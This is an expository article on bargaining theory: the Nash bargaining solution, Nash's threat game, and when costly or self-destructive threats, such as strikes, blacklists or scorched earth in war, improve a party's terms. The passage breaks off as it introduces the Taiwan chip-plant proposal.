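# Destroying one's own value to improve a bargaining position

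## The bargaining problem and the kinds of self-destruction

In bargaining, parties who would all gain from cooperating settle the terms of their cooperation. A union and an employer, for example, both want the plant to run but disagree about the wage. The terms depend heavily on how each side would fare if the talks failed, and a side that would fare better usually gets better terms. Yet bargainers also threaten to destroy things they value themselves, and sometimes they do it. Strikers, for instance, give up wages during a strike to try to win higher ones. The theory that helps explain when such a move is shrewd or merely wasteful builds mostly on the work of the mathematician John Nash.

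For years economists tended to agree that the outcome of a bargain depended on a vague "bargaining ability", as Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) recall in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) instead calculated how much each of two people should expect to get if both are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully aware of each other's tastes.

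### Ten dollars to divide

*The Bargaining Problem* (Housman, 2025) presents the problem as a classroom exercise. Two students have four minutes to agree in writing on how to split $10 and a bag of chocolate. If they fail, student A gets $4 and student B gets nothing. Even without the chocolate, the exercise includes all the elements of the theory.

The **feasible set** is the set of all pairs of payoffs that a deal could produce. Here it is every pair of amounts that add up to $10 or less, since the students could leave some of the money unclaimed. The **Pareto frontier** is the set of deals at which neither party can gain without the other losing, which here means the pairs that add up to exactly $10. The **disagreement point**, or threat point, is the pair of payoffs the two get if they reach no deal, here (4, 0). The **surplus** is what a deal yields beyond the disagreement payoffs, here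 10 − 4 − 0 = 6. Student A will refuse anything under $4, so the two are bargaining over the other $6.

The same calculation applies to an ordinary sale. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) gives an example in which Aruna values her house at £50,000 and Mohan values it at £70,000, so a sale creates £20,000 of value. But the housing market may pick up while they haggle, and then each would trade with somebody else, Aruna at a profit of £3,000 and Mohan at £7,000. The surplus from agreeing now is therefore only £10,000, and the price must be between £53,000 and £63,000.

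The **Nash bargaining solution** picks one point on the frontier. Write u₁ and u₂ for the payoffs from a deal and d₁ and d₂ for the payoffs of disagreement. The solution is the feasible pair, with u₁ ≥ d₁ and u₂ ≥ d₂, that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

Strictly speaking, the payoffs are utilities, which are numbers that represent a person's preferences, including preferences among gambles. Their zero point and scale are arbitrary, so the theory does not require comparing units of satisfaction between the two people.

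Nash derived the product from conditions that any reasonable solution ought to meet, and Housman lists four. The solution should be efficient, meaning that no other feasible deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off. It should treat the parties alike when their positions are interchangeable. Rescaling one party's utility should not change the deal. And if the feasible set loses some deals that the parties did not choose, they should still choose the same deal. This last condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the controversial one.

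The proof starts by setting the disagreement point at zero and rescaling the two utilities so that the pair with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No feasible pair can then add up to more than 2, because some mixture of such a pair with (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetrical set whose frontier is the line u₁ + u₂ = 2, where efficiency and symmetry make (1, 1) the solution. Cutting the larger set back to the original removes only deals other than (1, 1), so (1, 1) remains the solution.

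### When money can change hands

Maximizing the product of the two gains does not always make them equal. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap belongings and have no money. The product is largest when Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, which leaves Bill 12 units better off on his scale and Jack 5 on his. If they can also pay each other, and the same numbers are money values, they do better when Bill gives only the book for the pen, toy and knife. This raises the total gain from 17 to 18. The swap alone would give all 18 to Bill, so he pays Jack 9 and each gains 9.

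This is the case of **transferable utility**, in which payoff can pass between the parties one for one; Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, describe it as the case where players may make monetary side payments. If S is the largest total that the two can produce together, the frontier is the straight line u₁ + u₂ = S. Put S − u₁ in place of u₂ and the product becomes (u₁ − d₁)(S − u₁ − d₂), which is largest when the two brackets are equal. Solving for u₁ gives

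u₁ = (S + d₁ − d₂)/2 and u₂ = (S − d₁ + d₂)/2.

Each party gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus. Student A gets (10 + 4 − 0)/2 = $7 and student B gets $3, so each is $3 better off than with no deal. Aruna sells at £58,000.

Course notes for the Chinese University of Hong Kong's *MMAT5360 Game Theory* derive the formula more simply. Party 1 will accept no less than d₁ and can hope for no more than S − d₂. Because only the disagreement point distinguishes the two parties, the midpoint of that range is the natural compromise.

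The equal split is better supported than the general solution. Housman notes that when the acceptable deals form a right triangle, as they do with money, the first three conditions are enough to select the midpoint, so one can reject the controversial condition and keep the formula. Binmore and colleagues reach the same result by modelling the haggling as a series of offers and counter-offers. They show that two equally patient players share the surplus equally as the time between offers shrinks towards zero. The formula is a benchmark for evenly matched bargainers, since a party in a hurry gets less, and so, Muthoo adds, does a party with a greater dislike of risk.

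### Why anyone would worsen their own fallback

According to the formula, party 1 loses half a unit for every unit that comes off d₁, so self-destruction looks foolish. If student A tore up one of the four dollars in advance, for example, A's share of the deal would fall from $7 to $6.50.

But d₂ also enters the formula, with the opposite sign. Suppose A's act lowers A's own disagreement payoff by a and B's by b. A's share then changes by (b − a)/2, so A gains whenever the act hurts B more than A. Housman's rules forbade outside threats. Otherwise, A might have found a way to make failed talks cost A one of the four dollars and B three dollars of B's own money. This would move the disagreement point from (4, 0) to (3, −3) and raise A's share of the deal from $7 to $8. The full ten dollars would still be available, and if the students signed, the threat would affect only how they split the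 money. If failed talks instead cost A three dollars and B one, A's share would drop to $6.

Nash's 1950 paper excludes this possibility by considering only what he calls the simpler case, in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent, so the disagreement point is given. When the parties can choose what to threaten, the disagreement point depends on the threats they both choose. Nash analysed that case a few years later.

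A disagreement payoff that arrives because time has run out, like the $4 in the exercise, works differently from a standing offer that a party must walk out of the talks to accept. Suppose that Aruna and Mohan, equally patient and with no change in the market to worry about, would settle at £60,000. Muthoo points out that a rival bid of £59,000 would not help Aruna, because Mohan knows that she would not give up £60,000 to take it, whereas a rival bid of £65,000 would force him to match it. By the same reasoning, if student A could collect the $4 only by walking out, two equally patient students would split the $10 evenly, and A could burn the $4 without affecting the deal. The terms do depend on the income each side has while the dispute goes on (Muthoo's "inside option"), or on what it faces if the talks collapse against its will.

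### Sorting the moves

The moves called self-destruction differ in whom they hurt, when the damage happens, and whether the party would want to go through with them.

Self-destructive threats differ in whom they hurt. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a man who threatens to stab himself on a householder's porch unless he is given $10. Only the man would be wounded, so if the householder did not care, the threat would lower only the man's own disagreement payoff, and the formula would give him less. He has a chance only because most people would pay something to avoid a stabbing on their porch. In a strike, by contrast, the workers lose wages and the firm loses output, and a union may reasonably hope that the firm is hurt more.

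The timing of the destruction determines which part of the bargaining problem it changes. **Conditional destruction** happens only if the talks fail, so a union that threatens a strike and then gets its raise loses no wages. **Advance destruction** happens before agreement, and the loss remains even if a deal follows. Dasgupta and Maskin (2007), in *Bargaining and Destructive Power*, illustrate the difference with a union that stops maintaining the firm's machinery during negotiations. A threat of Nash's kind moves the disagreement point without changing the feasible set. Neglecting the machinery removes some of the deals that management would have liked best from the feasible set, while the disagreement point stays where it was.

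In *Strategic Bargaining with Destructive Power*, Manzini gives the more everyday example of a worker who fails to get a raise and becomes less effective at the job. This reduces the profits that would have to fund a later raise.

Destroying value in advance is therefore harder to profit from. In the formula, each unit lost from S reduces party 1's share by half a unit, on top of any loss through d₁. Student A's successful threat moved the disagreement point to (3, −3). If carrying it out early also destroyed two of the ten dollars, A would get (8 + 3 + 3)/2 = $7, the same share A had before doing anything.

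Destroying only one's own value in advance looks even worse. Schelling considers a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house because it is near his business, and who moves the business away so that he can truthfully say the house is worth only $16,000 to him. Even if the price fell by the full $4,000, he would be no better off than if he had left the business where it was and paid the higher price. If the buyer and seller split the gains from the sale equally, the price would fall by only $2,000, and he would be $2,000 worse off, before counting the cost of the move.

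People do occasionally destroy wealth in a dispute over money. Fox Business, in *Businessman torches $1M rather than paying his ex-wife, daughter*, reported that a Canadian businessman told an Ottawa judge he had withdrawn 1,050,000 Canadian dollars from six bank accounts and burned them in two bonfires. If he did, he made himself poorer along with his family. He had little to gain, because he faced a court rather than a counterparty who might settle. The judge found him in contempt and, according to Mann Lawyers' *A Burning Issue* (2020), imposed 30 days in jail and a fine that would grow daily after his release until he complied. The law firm writes only that he "claims" to have burned the money, and he would have had good reason to say so if he had hidden it.

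Only conditional destruction raises the question of whether the party would want to carry it out, since advance destruction has already happened. In Schelling's analysis, a shop that says it will cut its prices if its rival does is just reporting its own incentives. A price war would hurt both shops, but once the rival has cut its prices, the shop does best by matching the cut. A union that threatens a long and damaging strike over a few cents an hour has no such incentive, because if the firm refuses, the threat has already failed and the union would only harm itself by striking.

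A firm that sees this may ignore the threat, and whether a threat is believed can change the settlement by a good deal of money. In another of Muthoo's examples, a corrupt policeman catches Jake, who has stolen a million dollars, and the two bargain over a bribe. If the policeman reports Jake, Jake faces a heavy penalty and the policeman gets nothing. Muthoo concludes that they split the million evenly however severe the penalty is, because Jake knows that the policeman would rather have half a million than report him. The penalty would matter if the policeman could bind himself to report Jake whenever they failed to agree. Jake's payoff from disagreement would then be negative, and if he minded the penalty as much as losing $600,000, the bribe would rise to $800,000.

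This is why commitment is of interest. It is a step that makes a party carry out an action it would otherwise prefer to drop. Schelling's house-buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Commitment also weakens the rule that a threat must hurt the other side more than the side making it. That rule depends on the parties dividing the surplus evenly once they know the disagreement point. A driver who threatens to ram an old car with a new one has more to lose than the other driver, but Schelling observes that the threat may still succeed if the other driver believes it. The road is wide enough for only one car, so there is no surplus to split, and the driver of the old car only has to compare a dent with a short wait.

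## Nash's threat game: when a costly threat pays

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his theory of bargaining to cases where the parties can hurt each other without consent, which he had set aside in his first paper. The extended theory can be used to calculate what a threat is worth, provided that the parties would carry out their threats.

### Threats first, demands second

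Each party starts with a set of actions it could take on its own, such as striking, looking for other work or shutting the plant. Nash's model then has four steps.

1. Each party chooses one of its actions, or a lottery over several of them, as its threat.
2. The parties tell each other what they have chosen.
3. Each party demands a payoff, without knowing the other's demand.
4. If some deal could meet both demands, each party gets what it demanded. If no deal could, both must carry out their threats.

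The threats set the disagreement point before bargaining begins. To choose a threat well, a party has to know what it would get at the demand stage, so the analysis starts with that stage and works backwards to the threats.

Suppose there are 10 units to divide and the threats would leave each party with 1. Demands of 5 and 5 are stable, because neither party could do better by changing its demand alone. But demands of 8 and 2 are stable too, since the party asking for 2 would get only 1 if it asked for more. Nash removed this ambiguity by making the parties slightly unsure how much there is to divide. A party that raises its demand then gets a little more if the demands still fit, but is more likely to lose its whole gain over its disagreement payoff because they don't. When the payoff is money, only the total of the two demands matters, so an extra unit on either demand adds equally to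 the risk. The party with more to lose therefore lowers its demand first, and the demands settle only when u₁ − d₁ = u₂ − d₂, which splits the surplus equally. As Abreu and Pearce (2007) recall in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, Nash showed that his bargaining solution is the only outcome left as the uncertainty shrinks to zero.

Nash also derived the same answer from axioms, and his 1950 version of the paper for the RAND Corporation already describes both approaches. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) lists the axioms, including one that there is a way to limit each player to a single strategy without making player one better off. This axiom helps reduce a game with many possible threats to the simpler case of a fixed disagreement point, which Nash had already solved.

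### A contest over the difference

With transferable utility, party 1 can expect (S + d₁ − d₂)/2 from the demand stage. The total S doesn't depend on the threats, so party 1 wants d₁ − d₂ to be as large as possible and party 2 wants it as small as possible. The choice of threats is therefore a **zero-sum game**, in which one party's gain is the other's loss, even though both would lose from a breakdown.

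That makes the problem much easier, because every zero-sum game with finitely many actions has a value, v. According to the minimax theorem, which the Chinese University of Hong Kong notes explain, party 1 can guarantee an average difference of at least v, and party 2 can hold it down to v. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) credits the mathematician Lloyd Shapley with pointing out how simple Nash's solution then becomes. Party 1 gets (S + v)/2 and party 2 gets (S − v)/2.

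In the example game, player 1 picks the row, player 2 picks the column, and the first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| **Bottom** | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

Player 1 has the stronger bargaining position, even though the best outcomes are mirror images worth 3 in total and each player acting alone can secure an average of 0. The top row leaves player 1 one unit ahead of player 2 in both columns, while the bottom row leaves player 1 one unit behind. Player 1 therefore threatens to play the top row, v is 1, and the players divide the 3 units 2 to 1.

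As with the students' ten dollars, a single threat helps the party making it if it would hurt the other side more. If party 1 switches to a threat that would reduce its own payoff by a further c and party 2's by a further h if the talks failed, party 1 gains (h − c)/2 and party 2 loses the same amount. In the game above, if player 2 threatens to play the right-hand column, player 1's switch from the bottom row to the top lowers player 1's payoff without a deal by two units and player 2's by four. Player 1's share of the deal therefore rises from 1 to 2.

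The same gain follows from splitting the surplus from agreement. The threat lowers the parties' combined disagreement payoff by c + h, so the surplus grows by c + h. Party 1 gets half of that increase, but its own disagreement payoff falls by c, so its net gain is (c + h)/2 − c = (h − c)/2.

A party's best threat can be very different from what it would do to protect itself. In *Cooperative Two Person Generalized (Non-Zero) Sum Games*, Wiens describes a man who wants to spend the evening at a baseball game and a woman who wants to go to the theatre. Going together is worth 1 to whoever gets their way and 0 to the other. If each goes alone to their own favourite, he gets −0.6 and she gets −0.5. He could limit his expected loss to about 0.035 by going to the theatre 94% of the time, but that would be useless as a threat, because she would go to the theatre and probably find him there. Each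 one's best threat is to go to their own favourite. Because she would lose slightly less if they both did this, they agree to go to the theatre 55% of the time and to the baseball game 45%.

### A strike, a walkout and an act of pure self-harm

Suppose a union and a firm can produce 10 units together. If the talks fail, the workers could take other jobs, which would leave the union with 2 and the firm with 4. They could strike, which would leave each side with 1. Or they could turn down the other jobs without striking, which would leave the union with 0 and the firm with 4.

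| Union's threat | Union and firm if talks fail | Cost to union (c) | Harm to firm (h) | Union and firm under the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk away | 2, 4 | – | – | 4, 6 |
| Strike | 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | 5, 5 |
| Harm only itself | 0, 4 | 2 | 0 | 3, 7 |

The strike threat raises the union's share by (3 − 1)/2 = 1, while the threat of idleness, which would harm only the workers, changes it by (0 − 2)/2 = −1. A strike would make disagreement worse by 4 units and idleness by 2, but the threats have opposite effects on the union's share because the firm would bear most of the damage from a strike and none from idleness.

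In Nash's model the parties always reach a deal, so threats cost nothing. Actual talks sometimes fail. Suppose they fail with probability p whatever the union threatens. The strike threat then leaves the union 1 unit better off if the talks succeed and 1 unit worse off if they fail, so it is worth making only if success is more likely than failure. In general, a threat pays on average when

p < (h − c)/(h + c).

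The size of the cost therefore matters as well as the gap between cost and harm. A threat that would cost the union 100 and the firm 102 gains the union one unit in Nash's model. But if the talks have even a 2% chance of failing, the expected cost of carrying out the threat is two units, which is more than the gain. The expected cost is higher still if making the threat raises the chance of failure.

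The firm can also make threats. Suppose it could blacklist the workers with other employers if talks broke down, at a cost of 1 to itself and 2 to the union. The deals would then be as follows, with the union's share first.

| | Firm does not threaten a blacklist | Firm threatens a blacklist |
|---|---|---|
| **Union threatens to walk away** | 4, 6 | 3.5, 6.5 |
| **Union threatens to strike** | 5, 5 | 4.5, 5.5 |

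Whatever the other side threatens, the union does better by threatening a strike and the firm does better by threatening a blacklist. So both make their threats, which largely cancel, and the union ends up only half a unit better off than if neither had. But a breakdown would now leave the union with −1 and the firm with nothing, whereas without the threats it would have left them 6 units in total.

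### Threats against many people at once

When a threat hurts several people, their combined loss can more easily exceed the threatener's own. Kohlberg and Neyman give the examples of a small lender who obstructs a debt restructuring and a municipal employee who makes building permits expensive to obtain. To value such a position, they treat each possible group of players as one party facing everyone else, solve the difference game between the two sides, and average the results.

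In one example, each of four players gets 1 unit if player 1 cooperates, and all get nothing if player 1 refuses. With only two players, both would lose the same amount if player 1 refused, so the threat would gain player 1 nothing. With four, player 1 would lose one unit and the others three in total, and the threat raises player 1's share of the 4 units from 1 to 1.5. If refusing also brings player 1 a penalty of c, the share is 1.5 − c/4. The advantage disappears when c reaches 2, because player 1 would then lose as much by refusing as the other three players together.

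Kohlberg and Neyman apply the method to a regulator who must give approval before a large number of people can produce anything. The regulator's position is worth 25% of total output. But a regulator who refuses for no valid reason may face punishment. If the expected punishment equals a fraction c of the lost output, the value of the position is multiplied by (1 − c)², so when c is one half, the position is worth about 6% of output. A second regulator can help or hurt the producers. The two positions are together worth 42% of output if both regulators must approve, but only 8.5% if either can approve alone.

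### When the parties cannot trade payoffs one for one

Comparing h directly with c makes sense when both are sums of money that the parties could pay each other. Without such payments, the parties can still trade payoff by moving along the Pareto frontier, but only at the rate that the frontier allows. Suppose that around the likely deal, one more unit for party 1 costs party 2 r units, so that the frontier is the line r·u₁ + u₂ = K. Maximising the Nash product then gives

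u₁ = (K + r·d₁ − d₂)/(2r),

and a threat with cost c and harm h changes party 1's payoff by (h − r·c)/(2r). The harm must now exceed r times the cost.

In a variation on the baseball example, Wiens has the couple discover a restaurant they both like. The relevant deals then mix evenings at the restaurant with evenings at baseball, and each extra unit for the man means 1.5 fewer for the woman. The couple therefore choose their threats in a zero-sum game, where he tries to maximize 1.5 times his payoff minus hers and she tries to minimize it. A threat that would lower his payoff by 2 units and hers by 2.5 would strengthen his bargaining position if the rate were one for one, but here it would weaken it, because 2.5 is less than 1.5 × 2.

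At the Nash bargaining solution, the exchange rate r equals the ratio of the two parties' gains, (u₂ − d₂)/(u₁ − d₁). A threat therefore helps a party if it harms the other party more, relative to what each stands to gain from the deal. If party 1 stands to gain 4 and party 2 stands to gain 6, a threat that makes party 1 lose 1 unit, a quarter of its gain, has to make party 2 lose more than 1.5, a quarter of party 2's gain. This form of the rule gives the same answer whatever units one uses for each party's utility. On a curved frontier the rate changes from one deal to the next, so one has to work out the best threats and the rate together.

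### Why hurting only oneself backfires

Pure self-harm fails the test at every exchange rate, because h is zero. It also fails under solutions other than Nash's. Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, found that the best-known solutions to the bargaining problem all give a party more when its disagreement payoff rises while the feasible set and everyone else's disagreement payoffs stay the same. This property is called **disagreement point monotonicity**. Conversely, a party that lowers only its own disagreement payoff should expect a worse deal.

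Van Damme and Lang (2024), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, state the property more cautiously, because the party's payoff sometimes stays the same. They connect it with the advice in the negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes* to improve one's best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA. A worker who turns down another job offer to look desperate goes against this advice.

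Costly threats work because of a different property, which is that a party's share rises when the other party's disagreement payoff falls. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) adopts a strict form of this as an axiom in characterising solutions that divide the gains in fixed proportions. The union's strike threat lowers both disagreement payoffs. The fall in its own payoff reduces its share and the fall in the employer's raises it, so the union has to compare the two effects. Pure self-harm lowers only the party's own payoff, so it brings no offsetting gain.

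All this assumes that each party knows the other's disagreement payoff. Van Damme and Lang study what happens when each knows only its own, although both know that some deal would be better than none. If a party could get better terms just by claiming to have a good fallback, with no risk of a breakdown, every party would make the claim. They prove that when the frontier is a straight line and every combination of fallbacks is possible, a procedure that always ends in an efficient deal cannot give a party more, on average, for having a better fallback. Under such a procedure, a worker who secretly turned down other jobs would therefore get the same terms as before, and would suffer only if the talks failed. Similarly, if only the firm knows how badly a strike would hurt it, that knowledge can affect its expected share only if the parties sometimes fail to reach an efficient deal.

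### Would the striker strike?

The fourth step of Nash's model requires the parties to carry out their threats. In the example with 10 units, once the talks have failed, the union can strike and get 1 or walk away and get 2. It would rather walk away, so it needs a commitment that binds it to strike. Without one, a firm that knows the union's preference will treat (2, 4) as the disagreement point, and the union will get 4 instead of 5.

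Wen Mao's dissertation, *Essays on bargaining theory and voting behavior* (1994), analysed bargaining with and without commitment. If the parties cannot commit, the disagreement point is a Nash equilibrium of the underlying game, which is a pair of actions where neither party would gain by changing its own action alone. In the example this is (2, 4), because the union prefers other jobs to a strike and the firm prefers not to pay for a blacklist that can no longer win it anything.

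Nash required both parties to commit to their threats. Mao (1993), in *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining*, asked whether they would choose to, and added that choice to the model in three ways. With two parties, all three give essentially Nash's result. The table of deals with the blacklist suggests why. A union that commits to a strike gets 5 instead of 4 if the firm stays uncommitted, and 4.5 instead of 3.5 if the firm commits to a blacklist. The firm likewise gains half a unit by committing, whatever the union does. Neither party would want to be the only one without a binding threat, even though a breakdown would be far less destructive if neither had one.

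With three parties, the result can depend on the order of events. Two of Mao's three versions include an example in which not everyone commits. A review of *Commitments to threat strategies in Nash bargaining* notes that this example depends on the players announcing whether they will commit before anybody chooses a threat. If they choose their threats without knowing who else has committed, the difference disappears. Mao's dissertation adds that when many players bargain and can make side payments, it hardly matters whether commitment is available.

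Mao's two-party result is about wanting to commit, but a party that wants to commit may have no way to do it. Schelling's buyer, for example, had to find someone to take an enforceable bet. The usual advice to close off one's own retreat doesn't help in Nash's model, where Kohlberg and Neyman deduce that removing one of a player's strategies never raises the value of that player's position. Giving up alternatives can help only a party that has no better way to commit. A union that can already bind itself to strike gains nothing by making other work impossible.

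People may also be reluctant to use a commitment available to them. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, ran an experiment with an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. Before bargaining began, players could credibly commit to rejecting proposals. Responders used such commitments, but less than theory predicts.

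Nash's result also depends on how the parties bargain. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, replaced the single round of demands with alternating offers, in which talks may break down permanently before the parties agree. This risk makes a threat effective, because a party that rejects an offer may end up at the disagreement point. For example, if the disagreement point is (1, 1) and each rejection carries a 10% risk of breakdown, the party that makes the first offer can keep about 5.2 of the 10 units, and its advantage shrinks as the risk does. Houba and Bolt analysed the choice of threats in this setting with and without commitment, and in both cases their results differed from the standard ones. They could recover the standard results only by adding assumptions, which they conclude were implicit in the earlier analysis.

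### Threats that last as long as the talks

The threat of a real strike is easier to believe than the one in Nash's model, because a real strike usually takes place during the bargaining, when the union can still hope to influence the outcome. The union in Nash's model has to strike after the last chance of a deal has gone, when it can no longer gain anything by striking.

In *Extreme Equilibria in a General Negotiation Model*, Houba and Wen (2007) study such talks without assuming commitment. The parties take turns making offers, and after each rejection they spend a period in the disagreement game, where a union might strike or a firm might lock it out. A party will hurt itself in that period only if it expects to do worse later by holding back. Suppose that striking costs the union 1 unit for one period, and that the union values each period's income at 90% of the previous period's. Because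 the settlement outlasts the strike, striking is worthwhile if the union expects it to raise the eventual settlement by just over 0.11 units per period.

But both sides could equally well expect a strike to make no difference to the settlement, in which case the union has no reason to strike and the firm has no reason to offer more. So models of this kind generally have many equilibria. In some the parties agree at once, while in others they agree only after a costly delay or never agree, even though each is fully informed about the other.

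Abreu and Pearce narrowed the possibilities in 2007 with a model in which the parties can sign an enforceable contract at any time and each has a small chance of being stubborn. A stubborn party follows a fixed pattern of demands and actions whatever happens, and a rational party can pretend to be stubborn. When both pretend, they enter a war of attrition, each hoping that the other will give in first.

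If the payoffs in the example with 10 units are read as amounts per period, they show how a strike strengthens the union's position. Suppose that the union strikes and insists on 5, while the firm insists on 6. The firm would get 5 by giving in but gets only 1 during the strike, so it loses 4 in each period it waits. The union would get 4 by giving in and also gets 1 during the strike, so it loses 3. The firm is therefore likely to give in first, and the same is true for any demand by the firm above 5. If the workers took other jobs during the talks instead, the union would get 2 while waiting and the firm would get 4. The firm would then lose only 1 per period and the union 2, so the union would be the weaker party.

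Abreu and Pearce prove that, as the chance of real stubbornness approaches zero, each party can secure almost exactly the share it would get in Nash's threat game. It does so by demanding that share in every period, accepting nothing less, and carrying out its Nash threat while it waits. The two shares add up to the whole amount to be divided, so the parties lose almost nothing to delay when the chance of stubbornness is very small. A union can therefore get nearly all the benefit of a strike threat with a very short strike or no strike at all.

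Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, returned to the original two-stage game and developed a suggestion Nash had made but not pursued about how to choose among its equilibria. They then applied the same reasoning to repeated games with contracts, where they consider the enforcement of threats "much less problematic" than in Nash's one-shot model. Somebody still has to enforce the contracts, however. A firm that accepts a contract knows exactly what it will get, but one that accepts a promise about future wages has to guess how the union will behave. Abreu and Pearce note that when contracts are unavailable, the small chance of stubbornness no longer determines the outcome, and a wide range of outcomes is possible again.

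## Raising the price of victory: war, scorched earth and taxation

No court enforces contracts between states, and when their talks fail they may go to war. A state that expects to lose can still get better peace terms if it can make victory less valuable to its enemy, for instance by threatening to burn what the enemy wants to take. Economists have used similar reasoning to calculate how heavily a majority can tax people who would rather stop working than hand over everything they earn.

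### War as a costly lottery

War causes losses on both sides, so both would gain by agreeing beforehand on a division that reflects the war's likely outcome. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) makes this point with a simple model. Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a piece of territory. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting also causes losses of cA to A and cB to B, so on average it is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B.

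A peaceful division saves both sides' war costs, so the surplus from peace is cA + cB. Both sides prefer peace to war if A's share is between p − cA and p + cB. In Fearon's example, two players can agree on a split of $100, or each can pay $20 for an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Players who dislike gambling would accept a wider range of splits.

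Fearon's argument needs only the existence of this range and does not say where in it the two sides will settle. If the payoffs from war are the disagreement point and the sides split the surplus equally, A gets

p − cA + (cA + cB)/2 = p + (cB − cA)/2,

and B gets the rest. Each side's share is its chance of winning, adjusted by half the difference between the two costs. Fearon measures the costs relative to the value of the prize, so a state that cares more about the prize has a lower cost even if it would lose just as many soldiers.

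Now suppose that B can add k to A's cost of war at a cost of m to itself. If B bears m only when there is a war, its share of the prize rises by (k − m)/2, so it gains only if k is greater than m, as with the union's strike threat. If B bears m in advance, its share rises by k/2 but it has already lost m, so it gains only if k is greater than 2m.

For example, suppose that B can add 0.15 to A's cost at a cost of 0.1 to itself. A plan to flood its own fields if A invades would gain B 0.025. Spending the 0.1 on border defences in peacetime would gain B 0.075 in the settlement, which is less than the defences cost. The defences may still be worth building if they also make B more likely to win, because lowering p by 0.1 raises B's share by 0.1, whereas adding 0.1 to A's cost raises it by only 0.05.

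### Burning the prize

Scorched earth is the practice of destroying whatever an invader could use. Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.8 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. B can burn half the prize, and the result depends heavily on when B does so.

| | A and B if they fight | A and B under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| **No burning** | 0.7, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| **B burns half if it loses** | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.4 |
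| **War destroys half, whoever wins** | 0.3, 0 | 0.65, 0.35 |
| **B burns half beforehand** | 0.3, 0 | 0.4, 0.1 |

Without burning, B gets 0.2, equal to its chance of winning. If B will burn half the prize when it loses, A's payoff from war falls to 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.3. B's payoff from war stays at 0.1, because B burns nothing unless it has already lost. The surplus from peace is now 0.6, and B's share of the prize doubles to 0.4.

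If B burns half the prize beforehand, A's payoff from war is again 0.3, but only half the prize is left to divide. B ends up with 0.1, half of what it would have had by doing nothing.

The third row follows a model by Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining Versus Fighting*, in which the winner of a war gets only a fraction φ of the prize. The damage falls mostly on the side that is more likely to win, so it helps the weaker side even though neither side chose it. When the other costs are equal, A's share of the deal is φp + (1 − φ)/2. If war would destroy everything, the two sides split the prize evenly, however unequal their armies are. (Skaperdas also lets the sides choose how much to spend on arms, which depends on how they expect to divide the prize.)

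The prospect of destruction can also make a deal possible where none was before. If both players in Fearon's example are sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both. If they know that fighting would destroy half the money, each values war at $30, so they can agree on a split. Skaperdas gives the severe damage a nuclear war would do as one reason why there has not been one.

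B still has to convince A that it would burn the prize. Fearon stresses that states have reasons to misrepresent their resolve to get a better deal, and any weak state would like its enemy to believe that it would burn everything. In the table, a defeated B loses nothing by burning, but real losers usually have to go on living in the ruins. Suppose a defeated B would lose an amount x by burning half the prize. The threat improves B's terms as long as x is less than the 0.5 that A would lose. But if x is greater than zero, B would rather not burn anything once it has lost, so it needs a way to commit itself to burning.

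### When war is an outside option

These figures use the payoffs from war as the disagreement point. That suits both a crisis that may slide into war before diplomats can settle it and a war that continues while they talk. *The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev, 2003) models the second case much as Houba and Wen model strikes, with fighting in place of the strike. In the simplest equilibria, a settlement yields a surplus over what the states get between offers, and two equally patient states split it almost equally.

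But A may have to break off the talks to start its war. War is then an outside option, like the rival bid for Aruna's house, and it changes the deal only if it is worth more to A than the deal A would otherwise get. Economists associate this **outside-option principle** with Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton.

Suppose that neither side can use the prize until they agree, and that both are equally patient. Without the option of war, they would get 0.5 each. With p = 0.8, war is worth 0.7 to A, so B has to concede 0.7 and keeps 0.3. If B will burn half the prize on losing, war is worth only 0.3 to A. A would rather have half the prize, so B's share rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Threatening to burn a quarter would be enough, because it already lowers the value of war to A to 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.5, and threatening to burn more gains B nothing. If the two armies were evenly matched, war would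 be worth only 0.4 to A even without the threat, so B would gain nothing from making it.

While the option binds, however, the threat is more powerful than in the equal-split formula. A gets exactly what war is worth to it, so every unit B adds to A's cost of war gains B a full unit instead of half. B's own cost of war doesn't affect the settlement. Burning half the prize in advance is still a mistake, since it leaves A with 0.3 and B with 0.2.

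Slantchev objects to treating war as a lottery with a fixed outcome, because most wars end in a negotiated settlement rather than total victory. The lottery better describes a quick conquest, the kind of war many people fear over Taiwan.

### Should Taiwan threaten its own chip plants?

China claims the self-governing island of Taiwan and may one day try to take it by force. Taiwan is home to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's leading maker of advanced computer chips. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) proposes that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invades.

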